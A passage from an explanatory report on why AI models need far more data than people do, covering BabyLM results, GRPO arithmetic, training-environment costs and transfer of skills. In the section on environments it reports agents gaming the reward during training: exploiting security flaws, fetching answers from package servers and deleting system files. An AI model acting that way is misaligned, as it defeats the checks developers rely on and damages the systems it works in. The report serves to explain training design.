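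*Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting* gives reasons to doubt that the brain has a special learning rule. Researchers have proposed biologically plausible rules since 1949, and in Gwern's account none has done better than backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how to change each parameter. Human brains also look much like enlarged primate brains. Neither point is conclusive, because researchers may not have found the rule yet.

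### Sight, sound and touch

Words are only a small part of what a child takes in. Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006, from measurements on guinea pigs, that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits per second. By age 12, a child has been awake for roughly 200 million seconds and has received 2 × 10^15 bits at that rate. By this count, the child has had about four times as much data as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, if the model's training text is stored at 16 bits per token.

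How much data a person takes in depends almost entirely on how one counts redundancy. Gwern considers the raw bit rate meaningless because most of the signal is predictable. Someone sitting at a desk sees nearly the same thing from one second to the next, and vision models can represent a whole image in a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. If a person sees one new image per waking second and each takes 300 tokens to represent, the total by age 18 is about 110 billion tokens. That is within Patel's range of tens to hundreds of billions but almost 300 times less than the text DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on.

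People born blind or deaf are better evidence than either count. Vision makes up nearly all sensory data by volume, yet people born blind have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Patel concludes that people's intelligence doesn't come from the billions of sensory tokens. He adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. This is less convincing, because sign languages are full languages and a deaf child with signing parents may get plenty of conversation.

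Evidence from blindness shows that a person can do without most of the raw sensory data, so the large volume of visual input probably can't explain why children need so few words. The evidence doesn't show that the senses are unnecessary, since a blind child can still learn about objects and space by hearing, touching and moving around.

### Prior knowledge and learning to drive

Adults seem to learn new tasks quickly partly because hardly any task is completely new to them. Rachit Dubey and colleagues tested this in 2018 with a simple video game in which players climb ladders, avoid hazards and collect a key to open a door. They redrew the game to hide what players would recognise. They replaced the pictures of objects with uniform blocks, used background textures to hide which surfaces were usable, and made things with the same function look different. In another version, they rotated the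 game 90 degrees so that gravity pulled sideways.

Each change slowed people down. When the researchers masked the main visual cues together, the time to finish rose from under two minutes to over 20. Players explored almost at random, and many said they had resorted to memorising moves. On a smaller related game, the researchers also tested a reinforcement learning agent that sought out novelty. It did about as well without recognisable objects as with them, because it had never used knowledge of what the objects were. It did slow down when similar things no longer looked alike.

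Prior knowledge therefore made at least a tenfold difference in that game, and probably more, because players of the masked version still knew that objects persist and that pressing a key moves something. But people had to learn most of that knowledge first. The experiment explains why an adult beats an untrained network at a new game, but not how a child learned all this from so little data.

Driving is the most popular example of the gap, but much of the gap in this example comes from not counting people's prior knowledge. Patel says a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice. Waymo's cars have driven roughly 200 million miles by themselves, and Tesla owners have driven about 10 billion miles with the company's software steering under supervision. At an average of 30 miles per hour, that is about 6.7 million hours for Waymo and 330 million for Tesla.

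| Compared with | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hours of driving practice | 330,000 times as much | 17 million times as much |
| All 93,000 waking hours to age 16 | about 70 times | about 3,600 times |

Patel estimates that a gap of three or four orders of magnitude remains after counting the teenager's whole life. That fits Tesla but looks too high for Waymo. These ratios are imprecise because the companies don't train on every mile, and Waymo also uses billions of simulated miles.

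A self-driving car's network also has to fit on the car's computer. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for roughly 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each, and a small network needs more data than a large one to reach the same performance. A company also has to prepare its cars for accidents so rare that a teenage driver may never encounter them. Byrnes's proposed test, a simulated childhood followed by thirty hours of driving lessons, would be a much fairer comparison than counting miles driven.

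### What an infinitely large model would save

Patel puts frontier models at roughly 5 trillion parameters, so if one synapse counts as one parameter, the brain is 20 times larger. We can use the Chinchilla formula to work out how much data extra size can save. In the formula, the size penalty is A/N^a and the data penalty is B/D^b. When a developer divides a fixed compute budget in the best way, moving a little compute from one to the other no longer lowers the loss, which means that

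a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

The size penalty is therefore b/a times the data penalty, and together they come to (1 + b/a) × B/D^b. An infinitely large model has no size penalty, so its data penalty alone can be as large as that total. If it needs D' tokens to reach the same loss, then

B/D'^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b

and the saving is

D/D' = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

The data saving depends only on the exponents, because A, B and E cancel. For an infinitely larger model, the original fit's unrounded exponents (a = 0.3392 and b = 0.2849) give a saving of 8.5 times, and the corrected exponents from Besiroglu and colleagues (0.3478 and 0.3658) give 7.1 times. Patel rounds the answer to about ten. With the corrected exponents, a model 20 times larger would reduce the data needed by a factor of about four.

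The derivation assumes that the original model had the best balance of parameters and tokens, and most current models don't. Llama 3 8B is very small for the 15 trillion tokens it was trained on, so most of its excess loss comes from its small size. According to the corrected formula, an infinitely large model could match it with about 90 billion tokens, around 170 times fewer. Developers could apparently save a lot of data just by training larger models, but 90 billion tokens is still 450 times as many as a person gets.

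The formula is also least reliable for very large models trained on very little data. Besiroglu and colleagues left five runs out of their main fit, all with more than 2.5 parameters per token, because some large models in that group had losses up to 70% higher than others with similar compute. A person has about 500,000 synapses per token, far outside the range of the data.

Strong regularisation might prevent such failures. Kim and colleagues' regularised ensembles needed only about a fifth as much data as an ordinary recipe, so a factor of seven can't be the most that known methods can save. But multiplying the two savings gives only about 37, and that counts some of the benefit of size twice. Dividing DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ratio of 160,000 by 37 would still leave over 4,000.

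Using loss for this comparison has a deeper problem. Gwern notes that even GPT-2 already appears to predict the next token better than people do, although people are far better at most things they use language for. A person never reaches the loss that the derivation holds fixed, so the formula gives the amount of text a larger language model would save, not the amount it would need to reason like a person.

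### Practice inside a learned simulator

People can think through an action before trying it. Model-based reinforcement learning lets a program do something similar by using its world model for practice or planning. EfficientZero V2, which Wang and colleagues published in 2024, does both. Before each move, it samples a few candidate actions and simulates their consequences, running more simulations of the promising ones. It also reviews old experience with its latest model, so it can learn several times from a single real move.

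Wang and colleagues tested it on 26 Atari games, with a limit of 100,000 actions per game, or about two hours of play. On a scale where 1 is the human baseline, its mean score was 2.43 and its median was 1.29. It beat the human score in 15 games, but the results varied widely.

| Game | EfficientZero V2 | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 62,000 | 8,500 |
| Crazy Climber | 112,000 | 36,000 |
| Seaquest | 2,000 | 42,000 |
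| Private Eye | 100 | 70,000 |

The program does best in games that reward fast reactions and give points often. In Private Eye, a player has to search a large area for clues and return stolen items, and points are rare. A person can guess what to do with a clue or a thief, while the program has to reach a reward by chance before it can learn anything.

Dreamer 4, the Minecraft system that Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap published in 2025, starts from video instead. It learned most of how actions change the game from 2,500 hours of recorded play, of which only 100 included mouse and keyboard records. This suggests that a system could learn how the world behaves from ordinary video, which is abundant, and need only a little data about its own actions. However, Dreamer 4's rewards relied on labels in the recordings that marked events such as collecting an item.

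Language models have not had comparable success. A game has a fixed screen and a short list of actions, while an office agent may need to predict how a colleague, a customer or an unfamiliar website will respond. Pretraining teaches a language model a lot about what tends to happen next, but developers can't easily separate that knowledge from how the model acts and use it as a simulator. So far they have used simulation mostly for narrow purposes, such as having one model play the customer while another practises customer service. For code, they can run the program instead of simulating it.

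Byrnes also doubts that these systems explain how people save data. AlphaZero trained on some 40 million games against itself, and he argues that this number would still matter if nearly all of the games had been internal simulations. A person mentally replaying a chess game usually isn't taking in much else, so mental practice takes time away from new experience. Much faster unconscious practice would avoid this problem, but Byrnes finds that implausible. Dreamer 4 and EfficientZero V2 clearly save real experience, but they do so by using a great deal of simulated experience, and it is unknown whether brains simulate anything on that scale.

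### Models trained on a child's share of words

Training models on about as much language as children get avoids many of these problems. In the BabyLM Challenge, an annual research competition that began in 2023, participants train a model on at most 10 million or 100 million words. BLiMP, a standard test, measures how often a model gives the correct sentence a higher probability in pairs such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps".

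*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that the best model it reviewed, GPT-BERT, scored 81% on the grammar benchmark BLiMP after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual adults score around 90%. Children seem to process grammar much as adults do by age five, after hearing about 50 million words.

Rarer grammar is much harder for the models. To turn "the boy who is smiling can swim" into a question, a speaker has to move "can" to the front, not the first verb, "is". A version of GPT-2 trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a set of such constructions, where guessing gives 50%. On questions it barely beat chance, and training on 50 million words didn't help.

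More encouragingly, *BabyLM's First Constructions* (2025) reports that models from the 2024 challenge learned a wide variety of constructions, including some that look identical on the surface. Models trained on about as much language as a child receives evidently learn quite a lot of grammar, but not as reliably as children.

GPT-BERT's score also depended partly on larger models. A third of its training text came from the official BabyLM collection. Another third came from FineWeb-Edu, which was filtered with the help of Llama 3 70B, and the rest came from Cosmopedia, a collection of synthetic text. The word limit doesn't include the trillions of tokens used to train the models that filtered or wrote this text.

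Progress since then has been slow. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that no new entry in the 100-million-word track beat the GPT-BERT baselines on language tasks. The best new entry averaged 58.4, compared with 63.0 for the best baseline. In the 10-million-word track, a new entry won by one point. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) gives 80.75% as the best English BLiMP score on the 2026 multilingual leaderboard in early May. That score isn't directly comparable with GPT-BERT's 86%, because the organisers have limited the number of passes over the text since 2025. The full 2026 results are due at a workshop in late October.

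The competition also tested two of Frank's explanations, that children learn from their senses and from conversation. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that no entry trained on both images and text beat the baselines, and no entry that learned from a teacher model's feedback beat the best text-only models. This is weak evidence against his explanations, because few teams tried either approach and captioned photographs are a poor substitute for what children see, hear and touch. Training on speech to children didn't help consistently either. Bazin and colleagues cite a comparison in which models trained on 4.3 million words of such speech did no better on BLiMP than models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia.

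Frank's board-game example depends on in-context learning, which these models can't do reliably. Charpentier and colleagues wanted to test entries by giving them instructions in the prompt, but found that 100 million words of training data were too few for this to work. They cite earlier work in which the circuits needed for in-context learning formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, about 10 to 25 times the amount of language a person gets by adulthood.

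BabyLM models can go over their text up to ten times, which gives them an advantage over children, but they probably use far less compute. The 2025 GPT-BERT baseline had 120 million parameters and processed about 1.6 billion tokens, which takes roughly 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP. In a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged that 10^15 operations per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain. At that rate, a child's brain would perform 1.6 × 10^23 operations by age five, over 100,000 times as many as the model. Carlsmith's estimate is uncertain by a factor of 100 in either direction, but even the low end is over 1,000 times the model's compute. BabyLM results therefore don't show what a model could learn if it had as much compute as a child's brain and the same amount of language.

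### Gwern's conjecture

One way to use that compute would be Gwern's idea of training an extremely large network on a small, varied dataset with very big, noisy updates. The updates would push the network out of solutions that depend on memorised details, until it reached one broad enough that the noise couldn't push it out. He calls this catapulting.

He himself rates the idea "unlikely", and no experiment has tested it at the scale he has in mind. Min's results with smaller batches and Kim and colleagues' results with strong weight decay offer some support, but their gains are far smaller than the thousandfold improvement the idea would need to produce.

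Gwern suggests training models with several trillion parameters for relatively few steps, with a learning rate that repeatedly rises to high values. He would test them on arithmetic, small images and adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that fool ordinary networks but not people. If the models still failed on adversarial examples, that would be strong evidence against his explanation.

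### How much of the gap is real

The largest ratios mostly result from how the comparison is made. Counting the teenager's life before learning to drive reduces the ratio for Waymo from 330,000 to about 70, and differences in network size might explain a good part of the rest. For text, developers choose small models because they are cheap to run, and train them on far more subjects than any person studies. A developer who cared only about saving data could probably cut the number of tokens by a factor of ten or more with known methods.

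The real part of the gap appears when models are trained on the same number of words as people get. These models fall short of five-year-olds on some grammar and can't reliably learn a new task from an explanation. The amount of text models need for that second ability gives a rough estimate of the gap. Its basic circuits appear after a few billion tokens, and GPT-3, which could do many new tasks from a few examples, trained on 300 billion. A person manages with 200 million, so the real gap is perhaps 10 to 1,500 times. That is far less than a million times, but probably more than larger models and repeated training on the same text can close by themselves.

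A convincing sign of progress would be a model that trained on 100 million words, none of them written or selected by a larger model, and could then learn a new board game from its written rules and form questions correctly about 90% of the time. Success with ordinary training methods and around 10^23 FLOP would support the compute-for-data view, while success with a new learning rule and a BabyLM-sized amount of compute would support Byrnes. If models still failed with 10^23 FLOP and the best regularisation, it would be much harder to argue that they learn so inefficiently mainly because text is cheap.

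## How trial and error on tasks trains agents, and what it costs

Web text rarely shows how somebody finished a long job. A public repository holds the corrected program, but usually not the commands its author ran, the errors they produced or the fixes that didn't work. Developers fill this gap by having models practise such jobs through RLVR, very often using group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024).

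### One update, step by step

Suppose the task is the leap-year repair from the earlier agent example, and the checker is a set of tests hidden from the model. The model makes eight separate attempts. It picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the attempts differ. Two end with the full leap-year rule and pass, and the other six fail on the year 1900. The checker gives each pass a reward of 1 and each failure 0.

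GRPO then compares each reward with the rest of the group. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, give the usual formula:

score = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Here the mean is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each success scores (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each failure scores (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Training adjusts the parameters to make every token in the two successful rollouts more likely and every token in the six failures less likely, in proportion to these scores.

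To keep each update small, the algorithm limits how much of a change in a token's probability it rewards. If the limit is 20% and a token in a successful rollout had a probability of 0.10 when the model wrote it, the algorithm stops rewarding increases beyond 0.12. The model then makes new attempts with its updated parameters, and the cycle repeats.

Earlier algorithms trained a second network to estimate the model's expected score. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) explains, and this saves memory. However, every token in a rollout gets the same score, so when a successful attempt includes a pointless detour, the update reinforces the detour along with the repair. This mostly averages out over many rollouts, because useless detours also occur in failures.

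Developers use different versions of the formula. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which would give +0.75 and −0.25 in the example. Nathan Lambert notes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to tasks on which nearly every attempt has the same result. For instance, a single success among 64 rollouts scores +7.9. The choice seems to matter little, since Khatri and colleagues got similar results with either version.

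### When every attempt fails

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every score is 0 and the parameters don't change. The same happens if all eight succeed, because every reward again equals the mean. Khatri and colleagues got better final results when they left such groups out of the calculation and permanently dropped problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time.

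Hard tasks produce a lot of empty groups. If the model succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in a group of G rollouts is

1 − (1 − p)^G

For a task the model solves once in 1,000 tries, a group of 64 tries has a 6% chance of containing a success. The chance is 47% at one success in 100 tries and 96% at one in 20. Raising the success rate from 0.1% to 5% before reinforcement learning starts therefore produces about 15 times as many useful groups.

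Most of that initial skill comes from pretraining. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) credits pretraining with giving its base model the ability to produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning can then pick out the good ones. Demonstrations can add to this skill: *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes fine-tuning an open research agent on examples of agent behaviour before training it by trial and error.

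Patel's case for expert examples rests on this need for some initial success, but there are other ways to provide it. For DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek already had a reasoning model and examples of tool use without reasoning. It prompted the model to reason while using tools, and this worked occasionally, which was enough to begin reinforcement learning. Experts matter most where neither the model being trained nor any stronger model can do any of the work.

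### At most one bit per rollout

A pass-or-fail result contains very little information. A rollout with a 50% chance of success reveals at most one bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. At a 25% success rate, a rollout reveals 0.81 bits on average, and at 0.1% it reveals only 0.011.

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compares this with pretraining. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. A partly trained model can already predict much of the text, so Ord estimates that each token offers about 3 new bits for most of pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model must write a whole rollout before it receives its single bit.

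| Kind of training | Tokens per result | Most information per token |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, for most of the run | 1 | about 3 bits |
| Reasoning problems in early 2025 | about 10,000 | 0.0001 bits |
| Agent tasks that take a person about 1.5 hours | about 1 million | 0.000001 bits |

The last row uses Ord's guess about how many tokens OpenAI's o3 generated on such tasks. It implies that pretraining provides about three million times as much information per token as trial and error does, and the ratio grows as tasks get longer.

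Ord himself gives the main reply, that the one bit can be far more useful than the many. Whether a repair worked nearly always matters to the user, while much of what a model learns in pretraining, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment, is of no use to anyone. The bit counts are also upper limits on what training could teach, so they don't show how much a model absorbs in either kind of training.

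The rewards in a training run can contain very little information. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 200 steps, with 512 mathematics problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem. The rewards for these 1.6 million or so rollouts contained at most 1.6 million bits, or 200 kilobytes, yet the model improved on every mathematics benchmark tested. Two hundred kilobytes is too little to hold much new mathematics but enough to hold a great many choices between methods the model already knows. Ord suspects that improvements from so little information lack breadth.

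### More feedback from each attempt

Partial credit is the simplest way to get more information from a rollout. A checker that reports how many of ten tests passed has 11 possible results instead of two, which raises the limit from 1 bit to 3.5. But the tests have to measure real progress. If eight of the ten already pass before the repair, an agent that changes nothing still gets most of the credit.

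Step-level rewards score parts of a rollout separately. In one version of GRPO that Lambert describes, each step's score is the sum of the normalised rewards for the steps that follow. An agent that diagnoses the leap-year fault correctly and then makes a typing error could get credit for the diagnosis. But someone has to decide what counts as a good step, and a checker for diagnoses is much harder to write than a test for the year 1900. A model can score the steps instead, but training may then favour steps that score well without being good.

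The densest feedback comes from another model. In on-policy distillation, the student makes its own attempt, and a stronger teacher model calculates how likely it would have been to write each token in the same position. The score for a token can be written as

ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability)

If the student gave a token 40% and the teacher would have given it 4%, the score is −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. If the student gave it 10% and the teacher would have given it 30%, the score is +1.1. A rollout of 10,000 tokens therefore yields 10,000 scores instead of one. Ordinary distillation on the teacher's own text also gives feedback on every token, but it mostly shows the student situations that a good model gets into. Training on its own attempts also teaches the student what to do after it makes a mistake.

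Alibaba's 2025 report on Qwen3 compared reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation, starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest to 67.6% in about 18,000 GPU-hours, while distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. The comparison leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, which had to be improved by other means. Distillation therefore works well for passing on a skill or combining several specialists' skills in one model, but outcome rewards remain the usual way to reach a skill that no teacher has.

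### What a training environment contains

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes each agent task as a problem, an environment and a verification system. For the calendar fault, these would be the bug report, a sealed copy of the program with its files and tools, and the hidden tests. All three have to be consistent. If the tests check for something that isn't in the bug report, correct repairs fail and the update makes the model less likely to produce them.

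DeepSeek-V3.2 shows how a developer can produce such tasks in bulk. DeepSeek collected millions of reported faults from GitHub, along with the changes that fixed them, and filtered them for quality. An agent then installed the software each program needed and got the program's tests to run. DeepSeek kept an environment only if the known fix made at least one failing test pass and made no passing test fail. Tens of thousands of environments met this condition, in languages including Python, Java and C++.

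For office-style work, DeepSeek had an agent create the whole environment. In one example, the agent collects data on hotels, restaurants and attractions, and writes functions to look them up. It then sets a trip-planning task with many interlocking conditions. One condition is that lunch and dinner together must stay under 350 yuan if the second night's hotel costs 800 yuan or more. Finding a plan that meets every condition takes a long search, but a short program can check a finished plan. The agent also has to supply a solution that uses only the functions available to the model and passes the check. It then makes the task harder, step by step.

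DeepSeek kept only the invented tasks that its model had solved at least once in 100 attempts. A task that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts has less than a 10% chance of passing this filter, so the method mostly supplies practice on tasks the model can already sometimes solve, and few that are much harder. The tasks were still hard. In a sample of 50, an earlier DeepSeek model solved 12%, and the best closed model solved 62%.

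The checker also has to be hard to cheat. In the worked example, a rollout that finds the answer key scores +1.73, the same as a real repair, and the update makes the cheating more likely. DeepSeek reports that its agents often tried to game the reward during V4.1-Flash's training. Some exploited recently disclosed security flaws, and some got answers from the servers that supply software packages. Others deleted essential system files, which DeepSeek counted as failures.

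### Who builds environments, and what they cost

Developers build some environments themselves and buy others from specialist companies. Mechanize's *Sweatshop data is over* argues that the unspoken knowledge of experts now limits AI progress, and that good environments need top professionals as well as clever engineers. Mechanize sells environments, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the conclusion is plausible. In the trip-planning example, any programmer can check whether the hotel is in the right city, but judging which mistakes in a set of accounts matter takes an experienced accountant.

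Prices for training tasks and environments are mostly private, but interviews that Epoch AI published in early 2026 suggest that a task usually costs about $200 to $2,000 and a working copy of a website about $20,000. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

At those prices, the 85,000 agent tasks that DeepSeek used for V3.2 would have cost between $17 million and $170 million. The computing was probably far cheaper. Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement learning for an earlier DeepSeek model, R1-Zero, took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute, which implies about 2.7 million GPU-hours of pretraining. DeepSeek says that post-training for V3.2 took more than 10% of the pretraining cost. That would be at least 270,000 GPU-hours, or about $530,000 at the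 $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumes elsewhere. This is about $6 per agent task, although the same budget also covered mathematics and other work. An expert-built task would have cost at least 30 times as much as the computing used to train on it, which is probably why DeepSeek had agents build the tasks.

When rollouts are long and successes are rare, compute costs about as much as a task built by an expert. For a model with 49 billion active parameters, generating a group of 64 rollouts of a million tokens each and training on them takes about 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP. At 40% of peak speed and $3 an hour for an H100 chip, this costs about $50. The real cost would be higher, because chips usually run well below that speed when generating text and because long contexts need extra computation. If the model succeeds only once in 1,000 tries, about one group in 16 contains a success, so each useful group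 costs over $800.

The environments also need ordinary computers to run on. For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek had to support millions of sealed environments at once, and redesigned its system to fit more than 2,500 on each machine. The Tongyi report says that paying for every request to an outside service makes large-scale practice too expensive, and that changes in live websites make training less stable.

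### How open developers trained their agents

*DeepSeek-V3.2* gives the most detailed breakdown.

| Type of agent | Tasks | Where the agent works | Where the tasks came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 50,275 | Real web search | Agents wrote the questions |
| Software repair | 24,667 | Real programs | Existing faults on GitHub |
| Calculation with code | 5,908 | A real programming notebook | Existing problems |
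| General work | 4,417 | 1,827 synthetic environments | Agents wrote the tasks |

DeepSeek combined specialists into a single model, as it later did for V4. The single model performed almost as well as the specialists, and further reinforcement learning on all the fields together closed the gap. This stage ran for thousands of steps, and DeepSeek says mixing the fields stopped the model from losing one skill while it practised another.

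Other developers have worked on a similar scale. Moonshot's 2025 report on Kimi K2 says the company generated demonstrations of agents at work using more than 3,000 real software tools and over 20,000 invented ones. For Kimi K2.5, described in a 2026 report, Moonshot also used reinforcement learning to train a coordinator that splits a job among several agents. Zhipu AI's February 2026 report on GLM-5 lists more than 10,000 software environments in nine programming languages. Xiaomi built over 100,000 coding tasks from GitHub for MiMo-V2-Flash, then combined its specialist models through on-policy distillation. The counts are hard to compare because a single environment may hold one task or hundreds.

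Anyone can now produce synthetic environments on a smaller scale. *Agent World Model* (2026) presents an open-source program that generated 1,000 of them, covering subjects such as shopping, finance and travel. Each environment is a small application with its own database. The researchers ran 1,024 environment copies at every training step.

By September 2026, DeepSeek had automated more of the work. For V4.1-Flash, one agent chose a starting point in a real repository and designed the task, and another set up the environment and removed anything that might give away the answer. Several other agents attempted the task. An inspector read their attempts, looking for errors and ways to cheat, and a repair agent fixed what it found. DeepSeek also trained the model to write better tasks by rewarding it for tasks that were both difficult and correct.

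Some of those tasks came from mistakes in real use. Employees and outside partners sent back sessions in which the model had done badly, and DeepSeek recreated the situations so that the next version could practise them. This is in effect a slow substitute for continual learning, because only the next version learns from a mistake, after people and agents have turned it into a training task.

DeepSeek says that it trained V4.1-Flash with a standard procedure and that "essentially all" of the gains from post-training came from more varied and more easily checked data and environments. This is strong support for the data view from a company that publishes many algorithms of its own. But DeepSeek kept the procedure nearly the same, so we can't tell from its results how much the same data would have achieved with 2023 methods. Building the environments also required capable agents, which were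 products of earlier training.

### How gains grow with compute

Khatri and colleagues tested the training procedure directly in more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments. They trained models on about 53,000 mathematics problems, keeping 1,000 aside for testing, and found that the success rate R followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R0 is the success rate at the start and C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. A is the ceiling that the success rate approaches, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the success rate rises. B was about 2 for their best recipe. With that value, the model has made 20% of its total gain at half of M, 80% at twice M and 94% at four times M.

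Each doubling in the middle of that range adds 30% of the total gain, which matches the steady gains Amodei describes. But a developer who has seen only the middle of the curve can't tell how close the ceiling is.

Khatri and colleagues could predict the later part of a training run from a long enough start. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model and extended it to 100,000, and the model's success rate stayed close to the prediction. They had published this scaling law four months before Patel remarked that none was public, but it applies to one model and one set of problems at a time, so it doesn't predict how a larger model or more problems would change the results.

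The ceiling depended on the method. In one comparison, calculating the model's final outputs with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The software that generates rollouts and the software that trains on them give slightly different probabilities for the same token, and the less precise format increased these differences. Longer answers, larger batches and a larger model also raised the ceiling. The larger model overtook the smaller one using a sixth as much reinforcement-learning compute as the smaller one used. Many other popular changes only helped the model approach the ceiling faster. So method still mattered in 2025, at least for developers who had not yet adopted the best settings.

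Newer results are mixed. Cheng and colleagues fitted both the S-curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and the two fits were nearly indistinguishable up to 200 steps. Over another 150 steps, the model trained only on mathematics stayed close to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Forecasts were good for mathematics but much less reliable for coding and planning.

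Developers have published rising scores for agents but no comparable formula. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash kept improving on several coding benchmarks as training continued, including when it was trained in several harnesses. Raising the context limit to a million tokens further improved its scores on extremely long tasks. DeepSeek also merged the parameters of models from separate runs and started new runs from the merged model, so its charts don't show what a single longer run would have achieved.

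### What a thousand examples can teach

In early 2025, three results seemed to show that a language model could learn to reason from almost no data. In the table, AIME 2024 is a contest with 30 problems, and MATH-500 is a set of 500 easier ones.

| Experiment | Starting model | Training examples | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMO | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 817 | AIME 2024 | 16.5% | 57.1% |
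| s1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1,000 | AIME 2024 | 26.7% | 56.7% |
| RLVR with one example | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 1 | MATH-500 | 36.0% | 73.6% |

The LIMO and s1 teams both chose difficult problems and fine-tuned the model on long, careful solutions, many or all of which came from stronger reasoning models. The s1 team also made the model generate more reasoning by adding the word "Wait" when it was about to stop, which accounts for the last 6.7 points of its gain. The teams' starting scores for the same model differ partly because they ran the test differently and a single problem is worth 3.3 points.

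LIMO provides the best evidence about what the examples did. It used the same 817 examples to train Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model of the same size, which scored only about 10%. Since the training was the same, the difference came from what the two models had learned before. Qwen2.5 had seen much more mathematics in pretraining. The examples apparently taught it to use that knowledge in longer reasoning, trying an approach, checking it and starting again if necessary. s1 found that training on all of its original 59,000 examples was hardly better than training on the best 1,000, which also suggests that the model needed to see how to work through a problem more than it needed new facts.

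In the one-example experiment, Yiping Wang and colleagues gave the model the same problem repeatedly and used GRPO to reward correct answers. The model could already do most of the steps before training. One problem can't teach the algebra, geometry and probability in MATH-500, yet the model's final score equalled that of a model trained on 1,200 problems. The team later calculated that learning to present answers in the expected format explained 29 points of the 37.6-point gain. The remaining 8.6 points are a real but much less surprising improvement in getting answers right.

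Rulin Shao and colleagues went further in 2025 and rewarded a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at random. Its MATH-500 score still rose by about 21 points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the training must have strengthened the model's existing tendency to work through problems by writing code. Llama and OLMo models gained little or nothing from random rewards. Qwen2.5's training data may also have included the test problems. When Mingqi Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest word for word more than half the time.

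Results from larger runs are more mixed. Cheng and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning, giving each up to 1,024 attempts per problem. On mathematics, the trained model was usually better on a single attempt, but the original model often solved more problems at least once in 1,024 attempts. Training made the model more reliable at problems it could already solve, but less likely to try the unusual methods that a few other problems needed. In a sample of 240 questions, the average number of distinct methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66.

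The opposite happened on BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the original model rarely solved. Training on mathematics alone raised the model's success rate on a single attempt from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of puzzles it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. In the sample of questions, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that had not appeared in the original model's 16 attempts. These methods may not have been new, because a method that the original model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts.

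Making a rare success common is still valuable, especially for agents. If a job has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it finishes 12% of such jobs. At 99% it finishes 82%, without having learned any new steps. Over enough rounds of training, the model can also gain skills it almost never showed at first, because each improvement lets it solve somewhat harder tasks often enough to learn from them. The three experiments of 2025 were too short to show much of this effect. They show how little extra training is needed to bring out a skill already prepared by training on trillions of tokens, so the number of examples alone is a poor measure of how efficiently the model learned it.

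## Does skill from training environments carry over to new work?

Practising thousands of software repairs usually makes a model better at software repair. The four views differ on how well the same model will do work that has no training environment. Amodei expects broad practice to produce general problem-solving. On the data view, a model improves mainly at tasks similar to those it practised, so each new kind of work needs its own data.

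### Why practice has to be repeatable

Patel's test case in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* is computer use: operating ordinary programs and websites by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Models improved at this much more slowly than at code or mathematics, even though it ought to suit RLVR, since a program can easily check whether, for example, an order went through.

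Patel thinks what's missing is repeatability. For a coding task, a developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a program and compare their attempts. A thousand agents can't all try the same checkout on Amazon, because Amazon would detect and block them. A live website also changes between attempts, so one agent may start from an easier page than another, and GRPO would then reward its behaviour for a result that came from luck.

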